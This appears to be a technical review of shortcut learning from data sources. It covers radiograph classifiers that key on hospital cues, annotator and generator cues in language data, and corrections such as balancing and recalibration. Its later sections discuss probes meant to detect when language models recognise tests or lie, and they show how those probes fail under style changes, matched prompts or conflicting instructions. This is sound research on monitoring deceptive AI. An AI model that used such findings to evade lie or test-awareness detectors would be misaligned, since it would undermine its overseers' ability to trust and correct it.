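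DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset followed common practice, with 408 positive images from a repository assembled largely from figures in scientific publications and negatives from the NIH, which numbered 112,120 before the researchers excluded unsuitable views. The second drew both labels from the region of Valencia in Spain, though still from two repositories. Networks trained on either dataset did well on unseen images from the same dataset and poorly on the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second.

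DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss of performance. Simpler networks did no better, so excess complexity was not the cause. Another possible cause was a difference in labels. Published figures tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish images were labelled positive from a laboratory test and some may have shown normal lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance was still worse.

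They then used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the image x with many reference images x′:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's output. The method averages over the reference images and over blends of x and x′, and calculates the derivative at each blend. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

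A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch over the lung could reflect disease or the scanner's grain, and Compton and colleagues showed in their crop experiment that a tiny square from the centre of a radiograph is enough to identify its collection. A map that highlights only the lungs therefore does not rule out reliance on site.

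DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and positive images so that they looked negative. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as real disease would produce, but also different markers and borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned a redrawn image to its new class, so they must have used some of the features that had changed, but this test can't identify which.

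Editing one feature at a time is more conclusive. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the predicted log-odds. The log-odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect (P = 0.001 and P = 0.005). Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to its top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from selected images, so they show that the cues can change a prediction, but not how much the cues matter on average.

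Another approach examines the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one nuisance feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positives from the negatives, its feature is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast differed between positives and negatives in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The method can rule out only the features that the detectives can detect, and finding a shortcut in the data does not show that a particular model uses it.

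### Why a drop at a new site can mislead

The COVID-19 study is persuasive because the external drop, the checks on its cause and the edited images all indicate reliance on source. The drop alone would not be enough, because AUC can fall sharply on external data without any such reliance, as it did for the single-collection networks of Rafferty and Rajan. Images may look different, labelling rules may change or cases may be milder.

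Good external results can be misleading as well. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in the same way at the new hospital, a detector that relies on it will still perform well there, and any drop in performance on external data will understate that reliance.

Some measures fall even if the model ranks patients equally well. Precision, for example, depends on the prevalence π:

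precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × π / (1 − π)

At a given threshold, recall and the false positive rate do not change with prevalence, so halving the odds of the condition also halves the odds that a flagged patient has it, which lowers precision. Average precision is the mean of the precision measured as the threshold drops to each positive example in turn, so it falls too. The AUC does not depend on prevalence. When Badgeley and colleagues raised the fracture rate from 3% to 50% by discarding negatives at random, the area under the precision-recall curve rose sharply while the AUC hardly changed.

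In Altman's study, one detector trained on the German recordings had an average precision of 0.693 on German data and 0.445 on Chinese data, where the condition is half as common. Applying the formula above to the German results gives an average precision of at least 0.53 at the Chinese prevalence, so prevalence can account for at most 0.16 of the drop of 0.25. The AUC also fell, from 0.994 to 0.963, so the detector ranked patients less well on the Chinese recordings. Altman adjusts for prevalence by dividing each average precision by the local prevalence. This ratio rose from 216 to 278, which suggests that much of the drop comes from prevalence, but the ratio overcorrects when precision is high, because precision above 50% cannot double.

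The reverse direction is clearer. Altman's ratios imply that a detector trained on the Chinese recordings had an average precision of about 0.91 on Chinese recordings and 0.63 on the German ones. Prevalence was twice as high in the German recordings, which should have raised average precision, so it does not explain the drop. Reliance on the source need not explain it either, since each of these detectors was trained on a single collection.

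### An order for the checks

The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and the early ones determine which of the later ones are possible.

1. Count the positives and negatives at every source, including departments, scanners and recording periods, and calculate the site-only AUC for the test set. If it is close to 0.5, the recorded sources cannot have inflated the pooled AUC much. If no source has both labels, go to step 5.
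2. Calculate the model's AUC within each source, with confidence intervals, and compare it with the pooled AUC.
3. Match each positive with a negative on source and on patient variables, and count how often the model ranks the positive higher. Repeat this with randomly chosen negatives as a control.
4. Retrain with every institution wholly in training or wholly in test, keep the label rates in the folds similar, and compare the result with an ordinary split. Include a label that does not vary between sites, to see how much unfamiliar images cost on their own.
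5. Test at an outside hospital. Report the AUC, recalculate average precision for a common prevalence, and check whether labelling rules and case severity differ.
6. Use saliency maps to find suspicious cues, then edit those cues in the images and compare the effect with that of random edits of the same size.

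## Source cues in language data

Text also carries traces of its source, such as an annotator's usual phrasing or the layout of a benchmark question. Ding and colleagues showed this with clinical notes from two institutions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. The higher rate of pneumonia in some hospitals exists in the world, but in most of the language datasets below, the link between source and label comes from how someone assembled the data.

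### Annotators

Researchers build many language datasets by paying online workers to write examples, and a few workers often write most of the examples. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three such datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

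They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on each dataset with and without the annotator's ID in the input. They also trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators from the text alone, and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. They then held out all the examples from groups of five less productive annotators and compared accuracy on those examples with accuracy on a random split of the same size.

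| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without the ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising top annotators | 0.8 for the most productive | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
| Average change with unseen annotators (points) | −16.7 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Range over five groups (points) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to 6.5 | −4.6 to 2.5 |

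The gain from the ID in CommonsenseQA could be chance (P = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant.

In the multiple-choice datasets, the annotator ID can help a model by changing what other cues indicate. It cannot work like a site offset, because every question has one correct answer regardless of who wrote it. Suppose each question has two options, and the correct one is longer in 70% of Annotator A's questions but only 30% of Annotator B's. If each wrote half the questions, length alone does not predict the answer. A model that recognises the annotator can choose the longer option for A and the shorter one for B, and be right 70% of the time without understanding any question. If a new annotator writes like A but has B's habit, the same rule would be right only 30% of the time. In Bayes' rule, the source here changes the evidence term but not the starting odds.

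A drop in accuracy on unseen annotators could also mean that their questions are harder. Geva and colleagues tested this with the five most productive annotators in each dataset. They moved 10% to 30% of an annotator's held-out examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MNLI. Difficulty alone would not explain such a rise. Some of it may occur because one person may write several questions about related facts.

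The test also showed a benefit from familiarity with annotators whose questions were easier than average. Accuracy on their questions had not fallen when they were absent from training, so a simple held-out test would have missed the effect. The researchers changed which annotators were in the training set but not how anyone wrote, so they only observed the link between annotator and answer.

### Generators in preference data

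Developers often train language models on preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of q, for its content, and g, for the style of the model that generated it. If the same model generated both answers in a pair, g cancels, as a site offset does between two patients at the same hospital. If one model generated every preferred answer and another generated every rejected one, the difference in g predicts the label perfectly. A difference of 5 in g lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.007 even when the two answers' content is equally good. It also shrinks the gradient on the content term from 0.5 to 0.007, another case of gradient starvation.

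In a preference pair, the rejected answer can come from the same model as the preferred one, an earlier version of that model, an adversarial generator or a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the choice of source determines which distinctions a model can learn from the pairs.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several choices using the same 10,000 safety prompts. They trained six language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO scores an answer in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. A style shortcut therefore changes what the model writes. The model can lower the loss by imitating the preferred generator's style without becoming any less likely to help with a harmful request.

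To measure safety, the researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o, a larger language model, rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for the six models.

| Preferred and rejected answers | What decided the label | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset; model's own answer | Source | 57% | 31–69% |
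| Larger model's answer; model's own answer | Source | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer; model's own answer | Source | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs from the existing dataset | Human annotators | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

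A reward model is a network that scores answers. Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success for all six models, and the three methods that labelled answers by source gave the highest.

The training records fit the shortcut explanation. When GPT-4o's answers were preferred, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model's own answers were preferred. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost completely, while the preferred and rejected answers from a single model overlapped. Across the datasets, attack success was lowest when separability was moderate. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate may contain too little information about safety.

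However, the methods differ in more than the generator. When the source decides the label, nobody checks that the preferred answer is safer. The six models had already received some safety training, so some of their "rejected" answers may have been sound refusals. The pairs in the table's first row have the same kind of human-preferred answer as the original pairs, but the human-rejected answer is replaced with one from the model being trained. Average attack success is 57% with these pairs, compared with 26% with the originals. The replacement ties the generator to the label, but it also discards the human judgement about which answer was worse, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

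The comparison between the model's own answers (14%) and the pool of six models (28%) is fairer, because a reward model chose the pairs in both. But a model's own answers are also closer to what it would write anyway, which could make them easier to learn from. The ranking also depends on the measure. On a cruder keyword test, the pool of eleven models did at least as well as a model's own answers for all six models.

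Wang and colleagues tried to find the cue by removing possible differences between the preferred and rejected answers. For the pairs in the table's first row, one model's attack success was 51%. It was 49% after they equalised average length, 60% after they removed stray formatting and 53% when both answers in each pair were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these differences accounts for most of the problem, but the test could have missed small improvements because, with 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

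On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the choice of generator changed a model's average score by no more than 2 percentage points. The researchers say multi-model data improves general performance, but the scores they report barely differ. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would not have noticed the harm to safety.

Reward models not trained for such an experiment also show generator preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. Those trained on the Tulu project's preference data, which included Tulu's own answers, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on another dataset did. This evidence is observational, and answers from different generators may differ in quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by using counterfactual pairs, which exaggerate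 one feature of an answer, such as its length, and are meant to leave the rest unchanged.

### Tags that mark reliable statements

In the cases so far, recognising a source affects the answer a model gives. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found that a source can also affect how much a model learns from later examples.

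In one experiment, Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on invented aliases for famous people. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training examples contained questions about the alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "queen". The two tags were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

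In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag and a third had a tag the model had not seen before. The training included no questions about these aliases. When the researchers asked about them without mentioning the tags, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag than if it had carried the unreliable one. The tags meant nothing before the first stage and changed in each of 20 runs, so the difference must have come from that stage.

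They also varied how well the tag predicted whether a definition was correct. Let α be the share of reliable-tag definitions in the first stage that agreed with the answers, which was also the share of unreliable-tag definitions that disagreed with them. At α = 0.5, the tag carried no information and had no effect on learning, but the effect grew as α increased. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the first-stage answers contradicted the wrong ones.

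A site offset works at the moment of prediction, without changing the network's weights, and disappears if someone removes the hospital's traces from the image. A tag works during training, by changing the update that the model makes to its weights θ:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the loss on the tagged statement

where η is the learning rate. The effect remains after the tag is gone, because it is part of what the model now knows. A comparable radiograph network would learn less about pneumonia from new cases at a hospital whose labels had been unreliable, and this would affect its predictions for patients everywhere.

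One possible explanation is gradient alignment. A small training step on a definition changes the loss on a question about the same alias by approximately

−η × (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is large and the step improves the answer more. After the first stage, the gradients for new definitions and their questions were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Larger training batches, which should weaken alignment, also weakened the effect. But they lowered performance in general, so this evidence is inconclusive.

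Alternatively, the model may have learned to retrieve reliable definitions when it answers questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not recover the tag from the model's activations during a question, so the model probably does not look up the tag then. It might still store definitions differently depending on their tags.

One result fits neither explanation easily. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. In a variant that combined the two stages, it did better on those with the reliable tag. The basic effect also appeared in other language models and in a small image network, and it was stronger in larger language models. But all the data were artificial, and real documents rarely carry such a clear mark of reliability.

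### Probes for test awareness

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect something such as whether the model is lying. It is much like the linear classifiers that recovered the hospital from image embeddings. If the positive and negative examples come from different datasets, the probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead.

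Several teams have used probes to study whether language models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. The usual training set combines benchmark questions with real conversations, so format predicts the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately. She had a language model rewrite requests from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, as exam questions. For tests in casual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark.

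She trained one probe only on exam questions and ordinary requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The last two columns show how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Intended class | Probe trained on two kinds | Probe trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark exam questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | 0% | 100% |
| ShareGPT requests | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
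| ShareGPT requests rewritten as exam questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the exam format rather than prompt length or formal wording. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the exam questions and ordinary requests, and the probe classified almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout.

The second probe is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this training as recovering a genuine signal of context. The experiment removed the link between format and label, but the dataset still determined the label, since every "ordinary use" prompt came from ShareGPT and every "test" prompt came from a benchmark. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a score of 100% on such lines suggests that the probe recognised MuTual. The probe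 could also have recognised the style of the language model that rewrote the ShareGPT requests.

Matched prompts can remove the dataset cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as an ordinary request. The pairs matched in style, length and topic, and none came from the datasets used to evaluate the probe. But the researchers still had to choose words to announce a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combined the same task text with several such wordings and found that different wordings ranked language models in different orders. Averaging over more wordings could correct this, but using more tasks would not.

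### Probes for lying

Studies of deception often make a model lie by giving it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. If every deceptive answer follows one kind of prompt and every honest answer follows another, a probe can learn to recognise the prompt without learning to detect lies.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3. The probes distinguished answers given under honest instructions from answers given under deceptive ones, with AUCs of at least 0.998. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that detected false answers should have treated these examples as honest. But the AUC was just as high for them (0.999 in the 4-billion-parameter model) as for real falsehoods (0.998). The probes may have detected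 an intention to deceive, as Kumar acknowledges, but recognising the prompt would produce the same result.

The probes also failed when Kumar asked the models to answer in another style, such as that of a pirate or a robot. For the largest model, the average AUC fell to 0.485. A new probe, trained on four styles and using a different layer of the model, scored 0.983 on four other styles. Most of this recovery came from the change of layer, since a probe trained at the new layer without the extra styles scored 0.921. Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data instead.

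*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that, across 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer did.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested existing probes on false answers from language models told to play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, and on true answers from an ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt perfectly predicted the label. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted the label.

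They also built a test in which false answers followed instructions and true ones did not. For example, if the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer would be "(13)" and the false one "[11]". The table shows AUCs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth opposed to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
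| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the second row was trained on the same true statements after honest and dishonest instructions, so only the instructions could predict its training labels. It did worse than chance when the prompt was the same. The training method also matters, because another probe built from nearly the same data by a different method reached 0.824.

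Placing both answers after the character's prompt removes the prompt cue, but it also makes the true answer out of character and less probable. A probe that responds to either feature will therefore rank the answers the wrong way round. The result also depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so a probe that accurately tracked the character's beliefs would score below 0.5.

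The fifth row shows that matching the prompt does not remove every cue to the label. The probe was trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt, and its AUC hardly changed when prompts were matched in testing. But the true answers in its training data repeated information from the prompt and the false ones contradicted it, so agreement with the prompt still predicted the label. When truth and instructions conflicted, the probe's AUC was 0.032.

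To avoid this, the researchers included examples in the last probe's training data in which the model was told to answer wrongly. Its perfect score on the final test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 with matched prompts is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and on two others that set truth against a suspected cue, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

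## Keeping, correcting or removing the site signal

A developer loses nothing by breaking the link between source and label when the link is an accident of how the data was assembled. A hospital's pneumonia rate, however, reflects its patients and its labels. A model that uses the rate can be more accurate at that hospital and less accurate elsewhere, and researchers disagree about which effect matters more.

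### The case for keeping it

Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia is 40% at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B, and one patient at each has findings that triple the odds of pneumonia. The correct probabilities are 67% for the patient at A and 25% for the patient at B. A model that ignored the hospital would predict 50% for both. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted probability above 40%, that model would lead them to treat the patient at B unnecessarily.

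Lasko and colleagues defend using such information on broader grounds. Almost everything in a medical record depends on local practice, including which tests doctors order, when they order them and which machines they use. Removing every pattern that varies between sites would therefore remove much of the information a model uses to make predictions. They warn that this could be disastrous for performance, but they do not measure the loss.

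Whether it is legitimate to use the site signal also depends on the question the model is used to answer. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted deaths among patients hospitalized with pneumonia. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was right about what happens under usual care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Similarly, a site offset describes the patients a hospital currently X-rays, and it becomes wrong if the hospital starts using the model to choose whom to X-ray.

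When a network infers the hospital from the image, nobody can adjust how that hospital's prevalence affects the estimate. If prevalence at Hospital A falls from 40% to 20%, the patient with tripled odds has a 43% chance of pneumonia, but the network's estimate stays at 67%. If A buys the same scanners as B, the estimate may suddenly drop to 25%, although the patients have not changed. A doctor who sees 67% and then allows for the high local rate counts that rate twice. If developers keep prevalence out of the network and add it as a separate term, staff can see it and update it.

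Rates and practices change over time. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a location in both space and time, so the same hospital a few years later is a different site. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, who predict antibiotic resistance from health records, compared random splits of their data with splits by date. In 21 matched comparisons, testing on a later period lowered the AUC by an average of 0.04. AUC measures ranking, so it would not reflect a change in the overall resistance rate, which could cause additional error.

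### Local models and shared ones

The most direct way to keep site information is to train a separate model for each hospital. A local model learns the hospital's prevalence and what each finding means there, but it needs labelled cases from that hospital and learns nothing from the others. Lasko and colleagues cite an early comparison by Tim de Dombal, who worked on computer-aided diagnosis. He found that, at each contributing site, probabilities pooled from many sites did much better than those borrowed from another site, but not quite as well as the site's own.

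That result favours a compromise. Developers can train on pooled data with the site as an input and continue training when a new hospital joins, or fine-tune one shared model at each hospital. Lasko and colleagues call these approaches practical and effective, but prefer to divide the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each site, estimates the patient's underlying condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all sites, makes the prediction from those estimates.

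De Fauw and colleagues built a system that used eye scans to decide whether a patient needed a specialist. It first divided each scan into a map of tissue layers, then made its decision from that map. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the original type of machine and 46% on scans from another type. They retrained only the first stage on scans from the new machine, and the error rate on those scans fell to 3%.

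The approach worked because the researchers knew which intermediate quantities mattered and could label them, but it solves only part of the problem. In the causal model that Lasko and colleagues use, the site stops mattering once both the causes and the effects of a disease are known. Radiographs and maps of the retina show effects. Two hospitals whose patients differ in age, smoking or immunity would still have different probabilities of disease for the same map, so the shared model would need a local prevalence.

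### With and without a site indicator

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested whether models perform better with the hospital's identity as an input. They trained versions with and without this indicator on records from four medical centres. Across seven antibiotics for urinary infections in inpatients, tested at each centre, the version with the indicator had a median AUC of 0.765. The median difference between the versions was less than 0.001, and the team left the indicator out of the models it released.

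This is weaker evidence against site information than it seems, because the researchers apparently calculated each AUC within one hospital, where a site offset cannot change the ranking. A site indicator could have improved the AUC only by changing how much weight the model gave to other information, such as earlier infections. It would mainly improve calibration, but the comparison reports only AUCs.

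The centres also had similar resistance rates. When the team left out each centre in turn, the rate at that centre was within 3 percentage points of the training rate in 15 of 20 cases. The models also had 610 other inputs, which may have identified the hospital anyway. Still, the result shows that a site indicator need not improve ranking within hospitals, so developers who want a model for many hospitals can sometimes omit it without lowering AUC.

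### Balancing the hospitals

Developers who do not want a model to use hospital identity can remove the difference in prevalence between hospitals before training. Compton and colleagues did this in the 108 settings where they had measured the effect of adding a second hospital's radiographs. They kept all the images from the hospital with the higher prevalence and discarded negative images from the other until the two rates matched.

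| Effect of adding the second hospital | Settings | Balancing improved on plain pooling | Balancing did worse than plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered worst-group accuracy | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| Did not lower it | 61 | Up to 35 | 26 |

Balancing therefore almost always helped where pooling had done harm. But a network trained on balanced data from both hospitals also beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45 settings. In the other 12, leaving out the second hospital's data would have worked at least as well.

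The 26 losses probably come from discarding images to match prevalence. For pneumonia, prevalence is 1.3% in the NIH collection and 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR. Matching them removes 81% of the NIH images, leaving about 21,700 of about 113,000. For oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, prevalence is 26.0% in CheXpert and 1.2% in PadChest, and matching would leave only about 4,700 of PadChest's 100,000 images. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, the share of settings with a loss of accuracy fell from 27% to 16%.

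Part of the benefit may also come from higher prevalence rather than from any change in the shortcut. Discarding negatives raises the overall prevalence, from 17.5% to 26.0% in the oedema example, which raises the predicted probabilities. More positives then pass a threshold of 50%, so worst-group accuracy can improve even if the network ranks patients no better. A developer could get that part of the gain by lowering the threshold instead of discarding negatives.

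Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' prevalences were far apart, whichever hospital had the higher one. Predictions from a regression on the size of that difference and on the disease had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. As with the team's earlier regression, chance may account for some of the correlation.

Giving more weight to images with rare combinations of hospital and label avoids discarding data. Compton and colleagues did not test this method, but they cite earlier findings that, with enough tuning, it performs about as well as discarding images. The weighting can lose its effect when a large network fits every training image, as happened in the experiment on blond hair.

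### Why balancing can leave a dependence

Equal prevalences make the label independent of the hospital across the whole dataset. They do not make it independent among images that look alike. Suppose that both hospitals now have a prevalence of 25%, and that a hazy patch appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia at either one. A fault in A's scanner also produces haze in 50% of its healthy patients, compared with 10% at B. Among patients with haze, the probability of pneumonia is then

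A: (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 35%

B: (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 73%

In the balanced data, the hospital alone provides no information about pneumonia, but it becomes highly informative once an image shows haze. A network that cannot identify the hospital has to output an average across hospitals, which is 47% when they contribute equally. That average is correct only for balanced data. For a hazy image of unknown origin, the correct probability is 51% with the original prevalences of 40% and 10%, and 44% with the prevalences swapped. Training on balanced data has therefore not produced a rule that stays correct when the link between hospital and pneumonia changes.

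Compton and colleagues base this explanation on a 2022 theoretical result by Puli and colleagues, which showed that balancing can fail when the input does not fully reveal the shortcut. In support, Compton's group reports that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The features of the atelectasis networks identified the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels.

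The result for atelectasis has a simpler explanation. Its highest prevalence in the four collections is 3.7 times its lowest, the smallest ratio for any of the seven individual diseases. Balancing therefore had a weaker link between site and disease to remove, and the harm from losing images was more likely to outweigh the benefit.

### Averaging over the sites

Backdoor adjustment keeps all the data and changes how the model makes its prediction. The name comes from causal inference, where researchers use the same sum to remove the influence of a common cause. For an input x and sources z, the adjusted prediction is

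P(y | x) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The adjustment weights each source z by its share of the training data, P(z), whatever the input x. An ordinary model uses the same sum but weights each source by P(z | x), the probability that the input came from that source.

For the findings that triple the odds of pneumonia, the two terms are 67% for Hospital A and 25% for Hospital B. A network that recognises the hospital outputs that hospital's figure. If the hospitals supplied equal numbers of images, the adjusted model weights the two terms equally and outputs 46% for both patients. It does not need the hospital's identity as an input at the time of use, and recognising the hospital does not change the weights.

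Ding and colleagues applied the method to clinical notes from the University of Washington and MIMIC. They gave a logistic regression the text features and two inputs that identified the source, and fitted it in the usual way. To classify a new note, the method runs the model once for each source and averages the two results. They also multiplied the source inputs by a constant, using 10 for the published graphs. A larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the model is less likely to encode the source through the words.

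They then tested at different values of α, the positive rate in the MIMIC notes divided by the rate in the Washington notes. The training value was 0.4.

| Test data | Simple list of words | Sentence-BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| α below the training value | 0.01 to 0.02 worse | 0.01 to 0.02 worse |
| α well above the training value | 0.02 to 0.04 better | 0.04 to 0.06 better at the highest values |

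The figures are differences in AUPRC between the adjusted model and an ordinary one, and the pattern is what one would expect if the adjustment works. When α falls below 0.4, the Washington notes contain an even larger share of the positives, so recognising those notes improves a model's predictions, but when α rises, relying on the site makes them worse. Compared with the ordinary model, the adjusted one does slightly worse if the link between site and label strengthens, and better by a larger margin if the link weakens or reverses.

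This adjustment may be harder to apply to images. For an image from Hospital A, the term P(y | x, z) with z = B is the probability of pneumonia if the image had come from Hospital B. If every image from A carries A's marker, no training example pairs such an image with Hospital B. A logistic regression can still estimate the probability because it assumes that the source shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every note. A deep network makes no such assumption, and it can ignore the source input because it can infer the hospital from the image. The adjusted prediction would then depend mostly on how the network extrapolates.

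### Moving each group to a common prevalence

Recalibration leaves the network as it is and corrects its scores. Kina and Petersen start from a formula for converting a score r from a group's prevalence π_g to a reference prevalence π*:

new r = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)]

The formula is much simpler in terms of odds. It divides the odds of r by the group's own odds of disease and multiplies the result by the reference odds. In log-odds, it subtracts the group's offset and adds a reference offset that is the same for every group, so the choice of π* does not affect the ranking.

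That study used a chest drain as the cue instead of the hospital. The label was pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung, and a chest drain is the tube that doctors insert to treat it. In training, 75% of the images with pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without it, so the odds of pneumothorax were nine times as high with a drain as without one.

If the classes are of equal size, prevalence is 75% with a drain and 25% without. Take a score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain and 0.40 for one without. Moving both to a prevalence of 50% gives

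with a drain: odds 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, a score of 0.33

without a drain: odds 0.67 × 3 = 2, a score of 0.67

The patient without a drain now ranks higher. Two patients with drains stay in the same order, because the formula divides both their odds by 3. Any correction that always increases with r preserves the order within a group, so applying a separate correction to each group changes only how patients in different groups rank against each other.

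Kina and Petersen's two main measures use only such comparisons. One AUC compares positives that have a drain with negatives that do not, so relying on the drain as a cue improves the ranking. The other compares positives without a drain with negatives that have one, so relying on it makes the ranking worse. They fitted a separate calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighted so that positives and negatives counted equally, rather than applying the formula directly.

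| Network and data | Cue fits, before | Cue contradicts, before | Cue fits, after | Cue contradicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

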